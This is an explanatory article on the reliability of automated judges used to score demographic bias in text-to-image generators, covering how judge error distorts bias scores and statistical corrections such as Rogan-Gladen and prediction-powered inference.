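# Reliability of automated bias evaluators for generated images

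## How a bias score for generated images is produced

A text-to-image generator is a model that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. A prompt never specifies every detail. "A photo of a lawyer" leaves open whether the lawyer is a man or a woman, young or old, Black or white, so the generator has to fill in those details. When it fills them in the same way nearly every time, researchers call it biased. One picture of a male lawyer can't show this, so a test needs many pictures, and sorting thousands of them by hand is slow and expensive. Most studies therefore use a second model, called the judge, to sort the pictures, and researchers compute a number called the bias score from its outputs.

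### From prompt to score

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) followed the usual steps in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* They started with 100 words: 40 professions, 30 personality traits, and 10 each of activities, objects and places. They put each word into a template to make prompts such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer". These prompts are neutral, meaning they don't state the attribute under study (here gender). A generator uses random numbers, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. Lyu and colleagues had three generators each make 20 images per prompt, 6,000 in all. A judge then assigns each image to a group, and a formula turns the counts into a score. Two people also labelled all 6,000 images by hand so that the judges' labels could be checked against theirs.

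A bias score measures how far the generated images depart from a reference distribution, the mix of people they are compared with. Lyu and colleagues took an even split between men and women as fair. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 47,040 prompts with 8 images for each, uses world population data and, for occupations, American labour statistics. The choice matters because a generator that copies the American workforce faithfully is biased by the standard of an even split wherever that workforce is uneven. BiasIG also contains explicit prompts, such as "a male nurse", which test whether the generator follows an instruction about sex, race or age. Failing to follow the instruction is a different problem from a lopsided default, and Luo and colleagues score it separately.

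### Kinds of judge

Face-attribute classifiers are the oldest kind of judge still in common use, and the best known is FairFace. For *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) collected 108,501 photographs of faces, mostly from Flickr, and asked three crowd workers to judge the race, gender and age group of each. If at least two agreed, their answer became the correct label. A neural network was then trained to reproduce those labels. In use, a separate program first finds the faces in a picture, and the network classifies each one. A picture in which the program finds no face gets no label, which is often the right outcome. Crowded pictures are harder because the classifier doesn't identify which face belongs to the person the prompt asked for, such as a lawyer. Luo and colleagues left such classifiers out of their benchmark for this reason.

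In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained a model called CLIP to tell which caption belongs to which image. One half of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, the other half does the same for text, and the cosine of the angle between the two lists measures how well they match. To classify images with CLIP, a researcher writes one phrase per group, such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman". CLIP computes the match between the image and each phrase, a further step converts the matches into probabilities that add up to one, and the more likely phrase becomes the label. Researchers can classify images by any attribute they can describe in a phrase, without retraining the model. But because the probabilities always add up to one, even an empty courtroom is labeled as a man or a woman. Some researchers discard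 images where the highest probability is below a threshold such as 90%.

Other vision-language models, which take images and text together, answer questions in words. The researcher supplies the picture and asks, "What is the gender of the person?" The model can abstain by answering that the image does not show enough to decide. Luo and colleagues further trained a small model of this kind on the FairFace photographs and had it answer questions about sex, race and age in turn. When it answered "unknown", their software cleared the conversation and repeated the question, then discarded the image if repeated attempts failed. The resulting proportions for each group describe only the images that the model could classify.

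A general multimodal chat model can also judge images against a rubric, a written standard that may be several pages long. This lets it assess questions that have no short list of answers, such as whether a picture demeans the people in it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a grader of this type, which uses the consensus of 10 separate judgements to decide whether an image violates the company's content policy. Repeating the judgement reduces the effect of variation between runs, but doesn't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time.

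No kind of evaluator has become standard. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers and found several in use: classifiers, CLIP, question-answering models, and methods that label a generated image by its similarity to images already labelled.

### Letting a language model choose what to check

All of this requires first deciding which attributes to look for. Gender and race are obvious candidates for a prompt about lawyers, but less so for "astronauts cooking dinner on the moon". Open-ended methods use a language model to list the attributes.

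*OpenBias* (2024), by D'Incà and colleagues, uses a language model to propose a possible bias from a caption, along with its possible classes and a question to distinguish them. A question-answering model then answers that question for each generated image. The score is computed from the entropy of the answers, which measures how evenly they are spread over the classes. Entropy is lowest when every image gets the same answer and highest when all answers are equally common.

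*TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) compares images generated from a prompt with images generated from altered versions of it. It uses GPT-3 to propose the dimensions of bias that might matter for the prompt, then to rewrite the prompt once for each alternative along each dimension. For gender, one version specifies a man and another a woman. The generator makes 48 images for the original prompt and 48 for each rewritten one. A question-answering model describes all the images, and the method counts how often each concept appears in the answers. To calculate the similarity between two sets of images, it takes the smaller of the two counts for each concept, adds these up, and divides the total by the sum of the larger counts.

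In an invented example that counts only men and women, the original prompt gives 36 men and 12 women, one rewritten prompt gives 48 men, and the other gives 48 women. The original set's similarity to the male set is (36 + 0) / (48 + 12) = 0.6, and its similarity to the female set is (0 + 12) / (36 + 48), or about 0.14. TIBET's bias score is the average distance of these similarities from their mean, here about 0.23, divided by 0.5, the largest average distance possible with two alternatives. This gives a score of about 0.46. The score would be zero if the two similarities were equal.

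The language model's list can be wrong or incomplete. Chinchure and colleagues asked crowd workers which dimensions could plausibly be biased for 100 prompts. The workers agreed with 90% of GPT-3's proposals, but those proposals covered only 54% of the dimensions the workers identified. Coverage rose to 87% for familiar social biases such as gender and age, so the gaps were mostly in the less familiar biases that open-ended methods are meant to find. GPT-3 is long out of date, and a current model may well miss fewer.

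Later methods rely even less on a list of attributes. *AutoDebias* (2025) uses a vision-language model to find recurring features in the generated images, so it detects details like sleeve tattoos that OpenBias was not built to find. *MINETHEGAP* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) uses no named attributes. A language model writes varied interpretations of the prompt, and the score reflects how many interpretations don't resemble any generated image and how many images don't resemble any interpretation.

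### Two scores and what their averages hide

Take 20 images of "a lawyer", of which the judge labels 14 as men and 6 as women. The measured share of men, the proportion that the judge assigns to that group, is 70%. Lyu and colleagues use two formulas to turn such counts into a score. The absolute gap is

|n_m − n_f| / (n_m + n_f) = |14 − 6| / 20 = 0.4,

where n_m and n_f are the numbers of images labelled male and female. It runs from 0, an even split, to 1, a single gender throughout. The signed score drops the absolute value: (14 − 6) / 20 = +0.4. With 14 women and 6 men it would be −0.4, while the absolute gap would still be 0.4.

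The denominator includes only labeled images. If the judge had abstained on four of the men, the counts would be 10 and 6 and both scores would fall to 0.25, even though the images would be the same.

A report on a generator usually gives one score for many prompts, and the two formulas give different results when prompts are combined this way. The table shows an example with two prompts of 20 images each.

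| "A lawyer" (men / women) | "A nurse" (men / women) | Mean absolute gap | Mean signed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 / 6 | 14 / 6 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| 14 / 6 | 6 / 14 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 18 / 2 | 10 / 10 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 | 1.0 | 0 |

A generator that draws only male lawyers and only female nurses follows the stereotype for both jobs, yet its mean signed score can be zero. The mean absolute gap detects this imbalance, but it does not distinguish a generator that favours men in every job from one that favours men in some jobs and women in others. Neither average shows whether the imbalance is spread over all prompts or concentrated in a few. Chinchure and colleagues similarly argue that averaging in prompts for which an attribute hardly matters can mask a strong bias in the prompts for which it does.

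OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reported that, for prompts describing one person, 79% of the people in GPT-4o's images were male and 21% female. Only 46% of the prompts produced more than one gender in 20 attempts, and for the other 54%, all 20 images showed the same gender. The overall split therefore doesn't mean that a typical prompt yields about four men for every woman.

BiasIG calculates its score by taking the cosine of the angle between the vectors of generated and reference shares, adding one and halving the result. A higher score means less bias. Shares are never negative, so the cosine cannot fall below zero and the score cannot fall below 0.5. If the reference is an even split between men and women, a generator that draws no women still scores about 0.85. The eight generators that Luo and colleagues tested scored between 0.82 and 0.89 on an average over sex, race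 and age, which would look rather good to a reader who assumed the scale ran from zero to one.

### What a judge can see

A person in a generated image has no actual gender identity, ancestry or date of birth, so the judge can only assign perceived attributes, meaning the gender, race or age that an observer would infer from the person's appearance. Wan and colleagues note that "gender" in this literature can only mean perceived presentation. The true share, against which researchers check a judge, also depends on appearance, because it is the proportion of images that careful human labellers would assign to a group by looking at them. In FairFace, for example, the correct answers are crowd workers' judgments of the faces they saw.

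Evaluators usually sort the people in generated images into coarse categories. Only 6 of the 36 papers surveyed by Wan and colleagues covered more than two genders. Lyu and colleagues used two because the judges they were testing could output nothing else, and Luo and colleagues did so because they saw no reliable way to infer a non-binary gender from a picture. Race categories vary, partly because of which photographs were available. Kärkkäinen and Joo started with the US Census categories, split some of them, and dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders after finding too few photographs. That left seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. OpenAI's 2025 figures use the same seven. BiasIG uses four and omits Latino on the grounds that it is an ethnicity with no distinct look, but Kärkkäinen and Joo hold that annotators can judge it from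 the face.

These decisions affect what a score can measure. Neither list has a category for Native Americans, so a generator's score does not suffer if it never depicts them.

### Where a score can mislead, and who relies on it

The 0.4 for the lawyers could be misleading because of the judge, the sample or the interpretation. The judge may have labelled some women as men, or assigned a gender to an image with nobody in it. The sample may be unlucky or badly chosen. A generator with no preference would still give a split of 14 to 6 or worse, in either direction, for about one prompt in nine, and a different list of professions might give a different average. Even if the counts and the sample are sound, someone still has to interpret the 0.4, which depends on the reference distribution and on whether the difference harms anyone.

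Researchers who compare generators depend most heavily on these scores because they have no alternative at that scale. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice and colleagues, 2025) drew its models from the sharing site Hugging Face, which then hosted about 56,000 text-to-image models. BiasIG is a 2026 example, which Luo and colleagues used to rank both generators and methods for removing bias.

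Developers do not consistently publish demographic figures for their image generators. OpenAI published shares by gender, race and skin tone for GPT-4o in March 2025, but its 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 has no such figures, and neither does its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. Both cards use automated judges to count policy violations instead. In the later card, 0.36% of the prompts written to elicit hateful images resulted in a violating picture reaching the user, and OpenAI warns that the automated labels may contain errors. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) reports human preference ratings and mentions an automatic rater for factuality and variety of style, but it gives no demographic shares either. Measuring who appears in the pictures from these newer commercial generators is therefore left to outside researchers, and the eight generators in BiasIG include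 none from either company.

Luo and colleagues also suggest using their scores as feedback to correct bias in generators. A judge's mistakes would then affect the generated images as well as the report about them.

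## What theory says about judge error and the size of a bias score

We can use simple algebra to calculate how far a judge's mistakes move the measured share. We need the hit rate for each group, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which group's images the judge mislabels as the other's.

### How mistakes move the measured share

Take women and men as the two groups. Let p be the true share of women, a0 the judge's hit rate for women and a1 its hit rate for men. The images that the judge labels as women come from two places. It recognises a fraction a0 of the women, which gives p × a0. It also mistakes a fraction 1 − a1 of the men for women, which gives (1 − p) × (1 − a1). Adding the two gives

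measured share = p × a0 + (1 − p) × (1 − a1).

If both hit rates have the same value a, this rearranges to

measured share − 0.5 = (2a − 1) × (p − 0.5).

A judge with the same hit rate, a, for both groups pulls every measured share towards 50%, because it mislabels more images from the larger group than from the smaller one. The measured gap between the groups is 2a − 1 times the true gap. At a hit rate of 95%, a generator whose lawyers are 70% men is measured at 68% men, and the absolute gap falls from 0.40 to 0.36. At a hit rate of 80%, the gap falls to 0.24. Generating more images doesn't reduce this error, since the judge mislabels the same proportion of 200 images as of 200,000.

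Unequal hit rates also push the measured share in one direction. The two kinds of error cancel only when the judge mistakes as many women for men as men for women, which happens at

p = (1 − a1) / (2 − a0 − a1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same threshold for language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect. The raw score is too high when the true share of correct answers is below the threshold, and too low when it is above. If the judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, the threshold is 50%. A judge tested on a balanced set of images can therefore report the shares perfectly while mislabeling many individual images.

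Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung checked this with simulated generators in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023). They sampled real photographs, mostly of celebrities, in fixed proportions and gave them to a classifier with known hit rates. The table shows some results from the paper's supplement, with the two hit rates in the column headings.

| True share of the first group | Gender (0.976 and 0.979) | Black hair or not (0.881 and 0.887) | Young or not (0.749 and 0.852) |
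|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.1% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| 60% | 59.2% | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 70% | 69.1% | 65.4% | 57.0% |
| 90% | 88.0% | 80.3% | 69.0% |

The hair classifier mislabels about one image in nine, yet it measures an even split exactly. When the true share is 90%, its measurement is off by almost ten points. The age classifier is worse because it can make a biased generator look fairer than an unbiased one when they are ranked by absolute gap. It measures an even split as 45%, a gap of 0.10, and a 60% split as 51%, a gap of 0.02.

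### Inverting the formula

If the hit rates are known, solving the first equation for p gives an estimate of the true share:

p = (measured share − (1 − a1)) / (a0 + a1 − 1).

Teo and colleagues call their method CLEAM, for Classifier Error-Aware Measurement. They treat each image as having one of four outcomes (a woman labelled as a woman, a woman labelled as a man, a man labelled as a man, or a man labelled as a woman). They then model the counts statistically and solve for the most likely true share, which gives the formula above. They add a confidence interval based on how much the measured share varies between batches of images.

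Epidemiologists have used this correction for decades. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The test's sensitivity is the proportion of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the proportion of people without the disease who test negative. The Rogan-Gladen estimator adds the specificity to the proportion of positive tests, subtracts one, and divides the result by the sensitivity plus the specificity minus one. With a0 as the sensitivity and a1 as the specificity, this is the CLEAM formula.

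CLEAM's interval treats the hit rates as exact. Lee and colleagues, who apply the Rogan-Gladen estimator to language-model judges, use an interval that also allows for error in the hit rates. That error matters when the hit rates are estimated from a few hundred images.

Teo and colleagues tested the correction on generated images with human labels. They used StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, two face generators that take no prompt and were trained on photographs of celebrities. Crowd workers labelled about 9,000 faces from each for gender and black hair. The researchers then drew 30 batches of 400 images, ran four classifiers on them, and compared the average measured share with the share in the human labels. They also labelled about 2,000 images from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator. These generators are now old, but the same arithmetic applies to current ones.

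For gender on StyleGAN2, the best classifier had a hit rate of 0.947 for women and 0.983 for men. It measured the share of women as 0.610. The correction gives

(0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 + 0.983 − 1) = 0.593 / 0.930 = 0.638,

against a human-labelled share of 0.642.

A bias score depends on the distance from an even split, so even an error of three points can change it considerably. The absolute gap is 0.284 by the human labels, 0.220 by the classifier and 0.276 after correction. The classifier had an average hit rate of about 97% but understated the imbalance by more than a fifth. The weakest of the four classifiers, with hit rates of 0.801 and 0.919, measured the share of women as 0.532 and so understated the imbalance by more than three quarters.

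Teo and colleagues express the error as a percentage of the true share. On StyleGAN2, it ranged from 4.98% to 17.13% before correction. For gender, they report that the correction reduced the average error over the four classifiers from 8.68% to 0.90%. The 0.90% figure is probably slightly too low. Their corrected share for the weakest classifier is 0.636, but its printed hit rates and measured share give 0.626, which would be an error of 2.4%, still far below 17%.

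### Were the published improvements real?

Papers on fairer generators had reported gains smaller than these errors. Importance weighting, a 2020 method by Kristy Choi and colleagues, improved the share by 2.35% relative to its baseline. Two later papers, one of them by Teo and colleagues, claimed further gains of 0.75% and 0.32%. The smallest measurement error on StyleGAN2 was 4.98%, so Teo and colleagues conclude that classifier error may have affected some of these results.

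The comparison gives good reason to doubt the size of the gains, but less reason to doubt that they exist. If a judge has the same hit rates, a0 and a1, on two generators, subtracting one measured share from the other cancels the constant part of its error and leaves the true difference multiplied by a0 + a1 − 1. For any judge better than chance, the difference shrinks but keeps its sign. However, the error can change which generator looks closer to an even split, as with the age classifier.

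A new test of importance weighting in the supplement to *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* supports this. The measured share of the larger gender fell from 0.727 without the method to 0.680 with it. After correction, the share fell from 0.738 to 0.690, and the confidence intervals did not overlap, so the improvement was real. For black hair, the measured share fell from 0.729 to 0.716 and the corrected share from 0.803 to 0.785. The method helped there too, but it left much more bias than the uncorrected figures showed.

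### When the correction fails

The formula's result is only as accurate as the hit rates put into it. Teo and colleagues measured theirs on real celebrity photographs, because generated images normally have no labels. This worked in their case, where the best gender classifier had hit rates of 0.947 and 0.983 on the photographs and 0.940 and 0.984 on StyleGAN2's faces. But StyleGAN2 was trained on the same collection of photographs and produces similar close-up faces. The Stable Diffusion prompts also specified a photo of a face. There is less reason to expect hit rates measured on celebrity photographs to hold for watercolours of surgeons in masks.

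Suppose the judge in the StyleGAN2 example had recognised only 90% of the generated women, while its hit rate on photographs was still 0.947. It would have measured the share of women as 58.4%, and the correction would have raised this to 61.0%. The remaining three-point error would be as large as the one the correction removed in the real experiment.

When a judge is close to chance, the correction magnifies every other error because it divides by a0 + a1 − 1. This denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If both hit rates are 55%, J is 0.1, and a one-point sampling error in the measured share becomes a ten-point error in the corrected share. The result can even be below 0% or above 100%. A veterinary epidemiologist warned in 2003 that the corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the raw one, as Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias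 and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

Fiedler's main concern is measuring hit rates on one model and reusing them for another. In one test, a language model judged the answers that two smaller models gave to biology questions. J was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw judgements put it 12.7 points behind, and correction with shared hit rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Correction with separate hit rates for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

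These were text answers, but the same algebra applies to images. A method for reducing bias may change the style and composition of the pictures as well as who appears in them, and the judge's hit rates may change too. Fiedler recommends reporting both hit rates and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. A comparison can pass this check and still be wrong. On mathematics questions, the two values of J were not clearly different, yet correction with shared hit rates still produced a confident difference of 6 to 9 points, depending on the judge, between models that were almost tied.

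### More than two groups

With more than two groups, the researcher needs a confusion matrix, a table of how often the judge gives each label to each true group, instead of two hit rates. Multiplying this matrix by the list of true shares gives the measured shares, so multiplying the inverse of the matrix by the measured shares recovers the true ones. Teo and colleagues set out the version for three groups, and Lee and colleagues set out the general one.

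The number of error rates to estimate grows quickly with the number of groups. Two groups require two, while the seven race categories in FairFace require 42, and each rate needs labelled examples of the group concerned. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that sorted 1,000 items into six categories, with 200 labelled items for the correction. The corrected counts were closer to the truth in five of the six categories, but their standard errors were two to five times as large as those of the raw counts. The researchers suggest merging rare categories when examples are too few, which would be awkward in a bias study because the rare groups are often the ones of interest.

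Uncorrected error also affects rare groups most. A judge might recognise 80% of the people in some group and wrongly assign 2% of everyone else to it. If the group's true share is 2%, the measured share is 3.6%, and more than half of the images counted show people outside the group. If the generator never draws the group, the measured share is still 2%, which hides the group's absence.

### Errors that depend on the scene

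The calculations so far assume that the judge has one hit rate for women and one for men, whatever else is in the picture. That assumption fails for a judge that relies partly on context, which might recognise a woman more reliably in a hospital than on a building site. Experiments are needed to find out whether real judges do this, but arithmetic can show how much it would change the bias score.

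In a hypothetical generator's images, 30% of nurses and 70% of engineers are men, a gap of 40 points. The judge is biased towards labelling nurses as women and engineers as men. It correctly labels the gender of 99% of female nurses and male engineers, but only 80% of male nurses and female engineers.

In 100 pictures of nurses, the judge correctly labels an average of 24 of the 30 men and mislabels 0.7 of the 70 women as men, so the measured share of men is 24.7%. In 100 pictures of engineers, it correctly labels an average of 69.3 of the 70 men and mislabels 6 of the 30 women as men, so the measured share is 75.3%. The measured gap is about 51 points, but the true gap is 40. The judge has exaggerated the stereotype, although a judge with the same error rates for both occupations would have understated it.

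The usual correction makes this worse. Across both occupations, the judge recognises 93.3% of the 100 men and the same share of the 100 women, so a researcher who pooled the images would conclude that it was good and equally accurate for both. Putting those rates into the formula gives corrected shares of 20.8% men among the nurses and 79.2% among the engineers, a gap of 58 points, compared with a true gap of 40.

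| | Men among nurses | Men among engineers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| Measured share | 24.7% | 75.3% | 51 points |
| Corrected with pooled hit rates | 20.8% | 79.2% | 58 points |
| Corrected with separate hit rates | 30% | 70% | 40 points |

The judge's errors made the measured gap too wide, and the pooled correction widens it further because it assumes the errors shrank it. Averaging over the two occupations wouldn't reveal the problem, since the true and measured shares of men are both 50% overall.

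Correcting the results for each occupation with the judge's hit rates for that occupation solves this problem. Lee and colleagues propose the same kind of solution for language-model judges, whose errors can depend on the length or style of an answer. They suggest dividing the items into groups, correcting the results within each group, and then combining them. With generated images, the researcher has to know which feature of the scene affects the judge and have enough labelled images of men and women in every group.

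### Using a small human-labelled sample

It is safer to get the error rates from the generated images themselves. The researcher picks a random sample of them for people to label and uses the judge's mistakes on that sample to correct its result on the rest. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version of this idea that doesn't require hit rates at all. For a share, the estimate is

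judge's share in the large set − (judge's share in the sample − human share in the sample).

Suppose the judge labels 10,000 images and classifies 61% as women. People label another 500 images from the same generator and prompts, and find 315 women, or 63%. On those 500, the judge mislabels 18 women as men and 3 men as women, so it counts 300 women, or 60%. Its figure is three points too low on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 images is 61 + 3 = 64%.

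The precision depends mainly on how often the judge and the people disagree. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the 95% interval as the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors / n + variance of the judge's labels / N),

where n is the number of human-labelled images and N the number of others. In the example this is about 2.0 points. The 500 human labels alone would give 63% plus or minus 4.2 points, and matching the combined precision would take some 2,200 of them. The judge's labels alone would give 61% plus or minus 1 point. That interval is the narrowest of the three, but it leaves out the judge's systematic error, so it would be badly misleading.

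The Rogan-Gladen correction, with hit rates from the same 500 images, gives 64.1% plus or minus 2.2 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this correction in large samples. The difference is small for a good judge but large for a poor one. In *PPI++* (2023), Angelopoulos, John Duchi and Tijana Zrnic improved prediction-powered inference by weighting the judge's labels by how useful they are. If the judge is nearly guessing, the weight approaches zero and the estimate relies on the human labels.

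The next table follows from the variance formulas in Chen and colleagues. It assumes an even split, equal hit rates, and 100 human labels combined with an unlimited number of machine labels. Each entry is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without the judge.

| Hit rate for both groups | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered inference | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 426 | 500 | 526 |
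| 90% | 178 | 250 | 278 |
| 80% | 56 | 125 | 156 |
| 60% | 4 | 63 | 104 |

Where the number is below 100, the researcher would do better to ignore the judge and report only the human labels. With the Rogan-Gladen correction, this happens at any hit rate below about 85%. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with text. The human labels alone were more precise for all seven language-model judges they tested on one set of human preferences, although a judge did add precision on an easier task.

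But prediction-powered inference in its basic form requires the labelled sample and the large set to come from the same distribution. In simulations, Lee and colleagues found that its estimates became biased when the true shares in the two sets differed, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed correct as long as the hit rates were the same in both. In the example with 500 labels, the judge's errors would cancel for a generator that drew 22% women, so adding the same three points to that generator's result would make a correct figure wrong.

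For a comparison of generators, this means labelling a new random sample from each one. The sample must also cover each group for which a figure is reported. A sample pooled over all prompts can correct the overall share of women, but correcting the share for each occupation takes labelled images of that occupation. In the example of the nurses and engineers, the judge's errors cancel overall, so the pooled correction would be zero and the gap would stay at 51 points. At 100 labels per prompt, a study with 100 prompts would need 10,000 labels, more than the 6,000 images that Lyu and colleagues labelled in full.

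Small differences take many more labels to detect, because halving the margin of error requires about four times as many. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, calculated that if a language system were 5 points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes, it would take about 11,900 labelled examples to show a difference with 95% confidence. That was nearly four times the size of the largest suitable dataset at the time. The calculation assumes the greatest possible variance, so a typical study of image shares would need fewer.

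## Automated judges checked against human labels and against each other

Correcting a bias score requires knowing the judge's hit rates on generated images. Lyu and colleagues measured these rates for seven gender judges, most of them already widely used, by running each on the 6,000 images that two people had labelled.

### Seven gender judges on the same images

The images came from Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, which date from 2023 and 2024. Three of the researchers used 150 images to settle the labelling rules, and two labellers then labelled the whole set independently. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.86, where 1 means they always agreed and 0 means they agreed no more often than by chance. The labellers then discussed their differences and marked an image as unusable if they still couldn't agree.

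They could not assign a gender to 12.48% of the images, because the picture showed several people, nobody, or someone whose face was hidden or blurred. SD3 had the fewest of these (7.2%) and SDXL the most (18.3%). Men appeared in 63.5% of all images and women in 24.0%.

Three of the seven judges use CLIP. The plain version labels every image. CLIP-Prob discards an image if a separate program finds no face or if CLIP's probability for the more likely gender is below 90%. CLIP-Uncertain discards images that look more like an object than a person, and adds a third phrase for a person of uncertain gender. The other four judges are BLIP-2, a vision-language model that answers questions; Face++, a commercial face-analysis service; MiVOLO, a model built to estimate age and gender; and FairFace. The hit rates in this table cover only the usable images that each judge kept.

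| Judge | Usable images kept | Unusable images rejected | Hit rate for men | Hit rate for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 0% | 97.5% | 90.2% |
| CLIP-Prob | 19.1% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 94.3% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 66.2% | 45.1% | 96.5% | 37.4% |
| BLIP-2 | 63.7% | 38.3% | 98.8% | 88.3% |
| Face++ | 97.9% | 71.2% | 98.1% | 77.1% |
| MiVOLO | 98.9% | 15.0% | 98.8% | 81.4% |
| FairFace | 98.4% | 71.6% | 98.7% | 88.3% |

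All seven judges recognised men more reliably than women. The next table gives the resulting errors in the bias scores. The percentages are each judge's error in the overall score, the mean absolute gap. The numbers in brackets are its average error in the signed score of a single prompt, which runs from −1 to +1. Based on the human labels, the mean absolute gap was 0.752 for SDXL, 0.730 for SD3 and 0.631 for Dreamlike.

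| Judge | SDXL | SD3 | Dreamlike |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −8.78% (0.137) | −3.97% (0.098) | −4.91% (0.150) |
| CLIP-Prob | +9.04% (0.503) | +8.77% (0.526) | +26.95% (0.443) |
| CLIP-Uncertain | +8.11% (0.257) | +4.66% (0.389) | +13.80% (0.532) |
| BLIP-2 | +5.85% (0.245) | +3.42% (0.188) | +4.91% (0.298) |
| Face++ | +2.13% (0.112) | no predictions | −5.87% (0.175) |
| MiVOLO | +0.93% (0.158) | −1.92% (0.073) | −2.85% (0.209) |
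| FairFace | +1.46% (0.092) | −0.55% (0.053) | −5.55% (0.108) |

CLIP-Prob has the highest accuracy of the seven evaluators, 98.2% on the images it keeps. Its developers had reported 98% agreement with human labels. But it also has the largest error in the overall score. It discards 4,244 of about 5,250 usable images, leaving three or four per prompt for each generator instead of 17 or 18.

The absolute gap tends to be larger with fewer images. Suppose a prompt produces men and women equally often. With 20 images, chance alone gives an average gap of 0.18. With three images, the average is 0.5, because the gap is 1 when all three people have the same gender, which happens one time in four, and 1/3 otherwise. With a single image, the gap is always 1. A prompt that only produces men has a gap of 1 whatever the number of images, so discarding images inflates the score most for generators closer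 to balance.

CLIP-Prob raised the bias score of Dreamlike, the most balanced of the three generators, from 0.631 to 0.801, and overstated the other two generators' scores by about 9%. As a result, Dreamlike moved from least biased to second most biased, ranking as more biased than SD3. The images that pass the filter may also be unrepresentative, since CLIP's confidence is presumably highest for people who look conventionally masculine or feminine.

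MiVOLO's overall score is within 3% of the human one for every generator, the best record of the seven, but it is much less accurate on individual prompts. Its average error per prompt on Dreamlike is 0.209, equivalent to about two mislabelled people, since mislabelling one person in 20 usable images changes a prompt's signed score by 0.1. These errors make some prompts look more skewed than they are and others less, so they mostly cancel in the average. FairFace's error per prompt on Dreamlike is about half as large, although its overall score is further off. On this evidence, MiVOLO would be adequate for ranking the three generators, but FairFace would be better for identifying which professions are skewed.

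On SD3, CLIP's error was about seven times as large as FairFace's (3.97% versus 0.55%), a gap Lyu and colleagues emphasise. On Dreamlike, CLIP was slightly closer than FairFace to the human score.

They then built their own judge, CLIP-Enhance, from the best parts of the others. It uses FairFace's face detector to discard images without a clear face, and a second program to discard images in which another person appears at least half as large as the main one. It then crops the image to one person and uses CLIP to assign a gender. CLIP-Enhance rejected 82.9% of the unusable images and kept 97.5% of the usable ones. Its overall scores were off by 0.47% to 1.23%, and its errors per prompt were the smallest of all the judges.

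But Lyu and colleagues designed CLIP-Enhance after studying how the other judges failed on these 6,000 images, and they tested it on the same images. It would probably do somewhat worse on new generators and prompts. The basic idea, to check for one clear face before assigning a gender, is sensible and should carry over better than the exact figures.

### Forced answers and abstention

Letting a judge abstain keeps empty rooms and crowds out of the count of men and women only if it abstains on the right images. BLIP-2 gave an answer for 64% of the usable images, where people could see the person's gender, and 62% of the unusable ones, so its abstentions were almost unrelated to whether an image was usable.

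*FairJudge* (Al Sahili, Fetanat et al., 2025) tried to improve how general multimodal models abstain by giving them explicit instructions. The model chooses from a closed list of labels for gender, race, age, religion, culture and disability. It must point to visible evidence for each choice and answer "unspecified" when the evidence is insufficient. The judges were GPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 4, which newer models have since overtaken.

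To test whether abstention helped, Al Sahili and colleagues removed the "unspecified" option. Llama 4's accuracy fell from 69% to 35% on race and from 88% to 9% on religion. It also fell from 99% to 45% on gender, which is worse than guessing between two labels. Overconfident guesses can't explain that, so something else probably went wrong, such as answers in a format that the software couldn't read. For Gemini, the comparison is between 2.5 Pro when forced to answer and 1.5 Pro when allowed to abstain, and the forced-answer result for GPT-4.1 is missing. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how much abstention itself improves a judge.

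The accuracy of an abstaining judge also depends on how researchers score its abstentions. In this experiment, Al Sahili and colleagues counted "unspecified" as an error for gender, race and age, left it out of the calculation for religion and culture, and treated it as "no disability" for disability. Leaving abstentions out can make a judge look better because it skips the hard images, as CLIP-Prob does. Under the disability rule, a judge that abstained every time would score 87% on the researchers' own set of 469 generated images, because 87% of them have no disability label. GPT-4.1 scored 93%, Llama 4 90%, Gemini 80% and CLIP 36%. Much of the other judges' lead over CLIP could come from abstaining by default.

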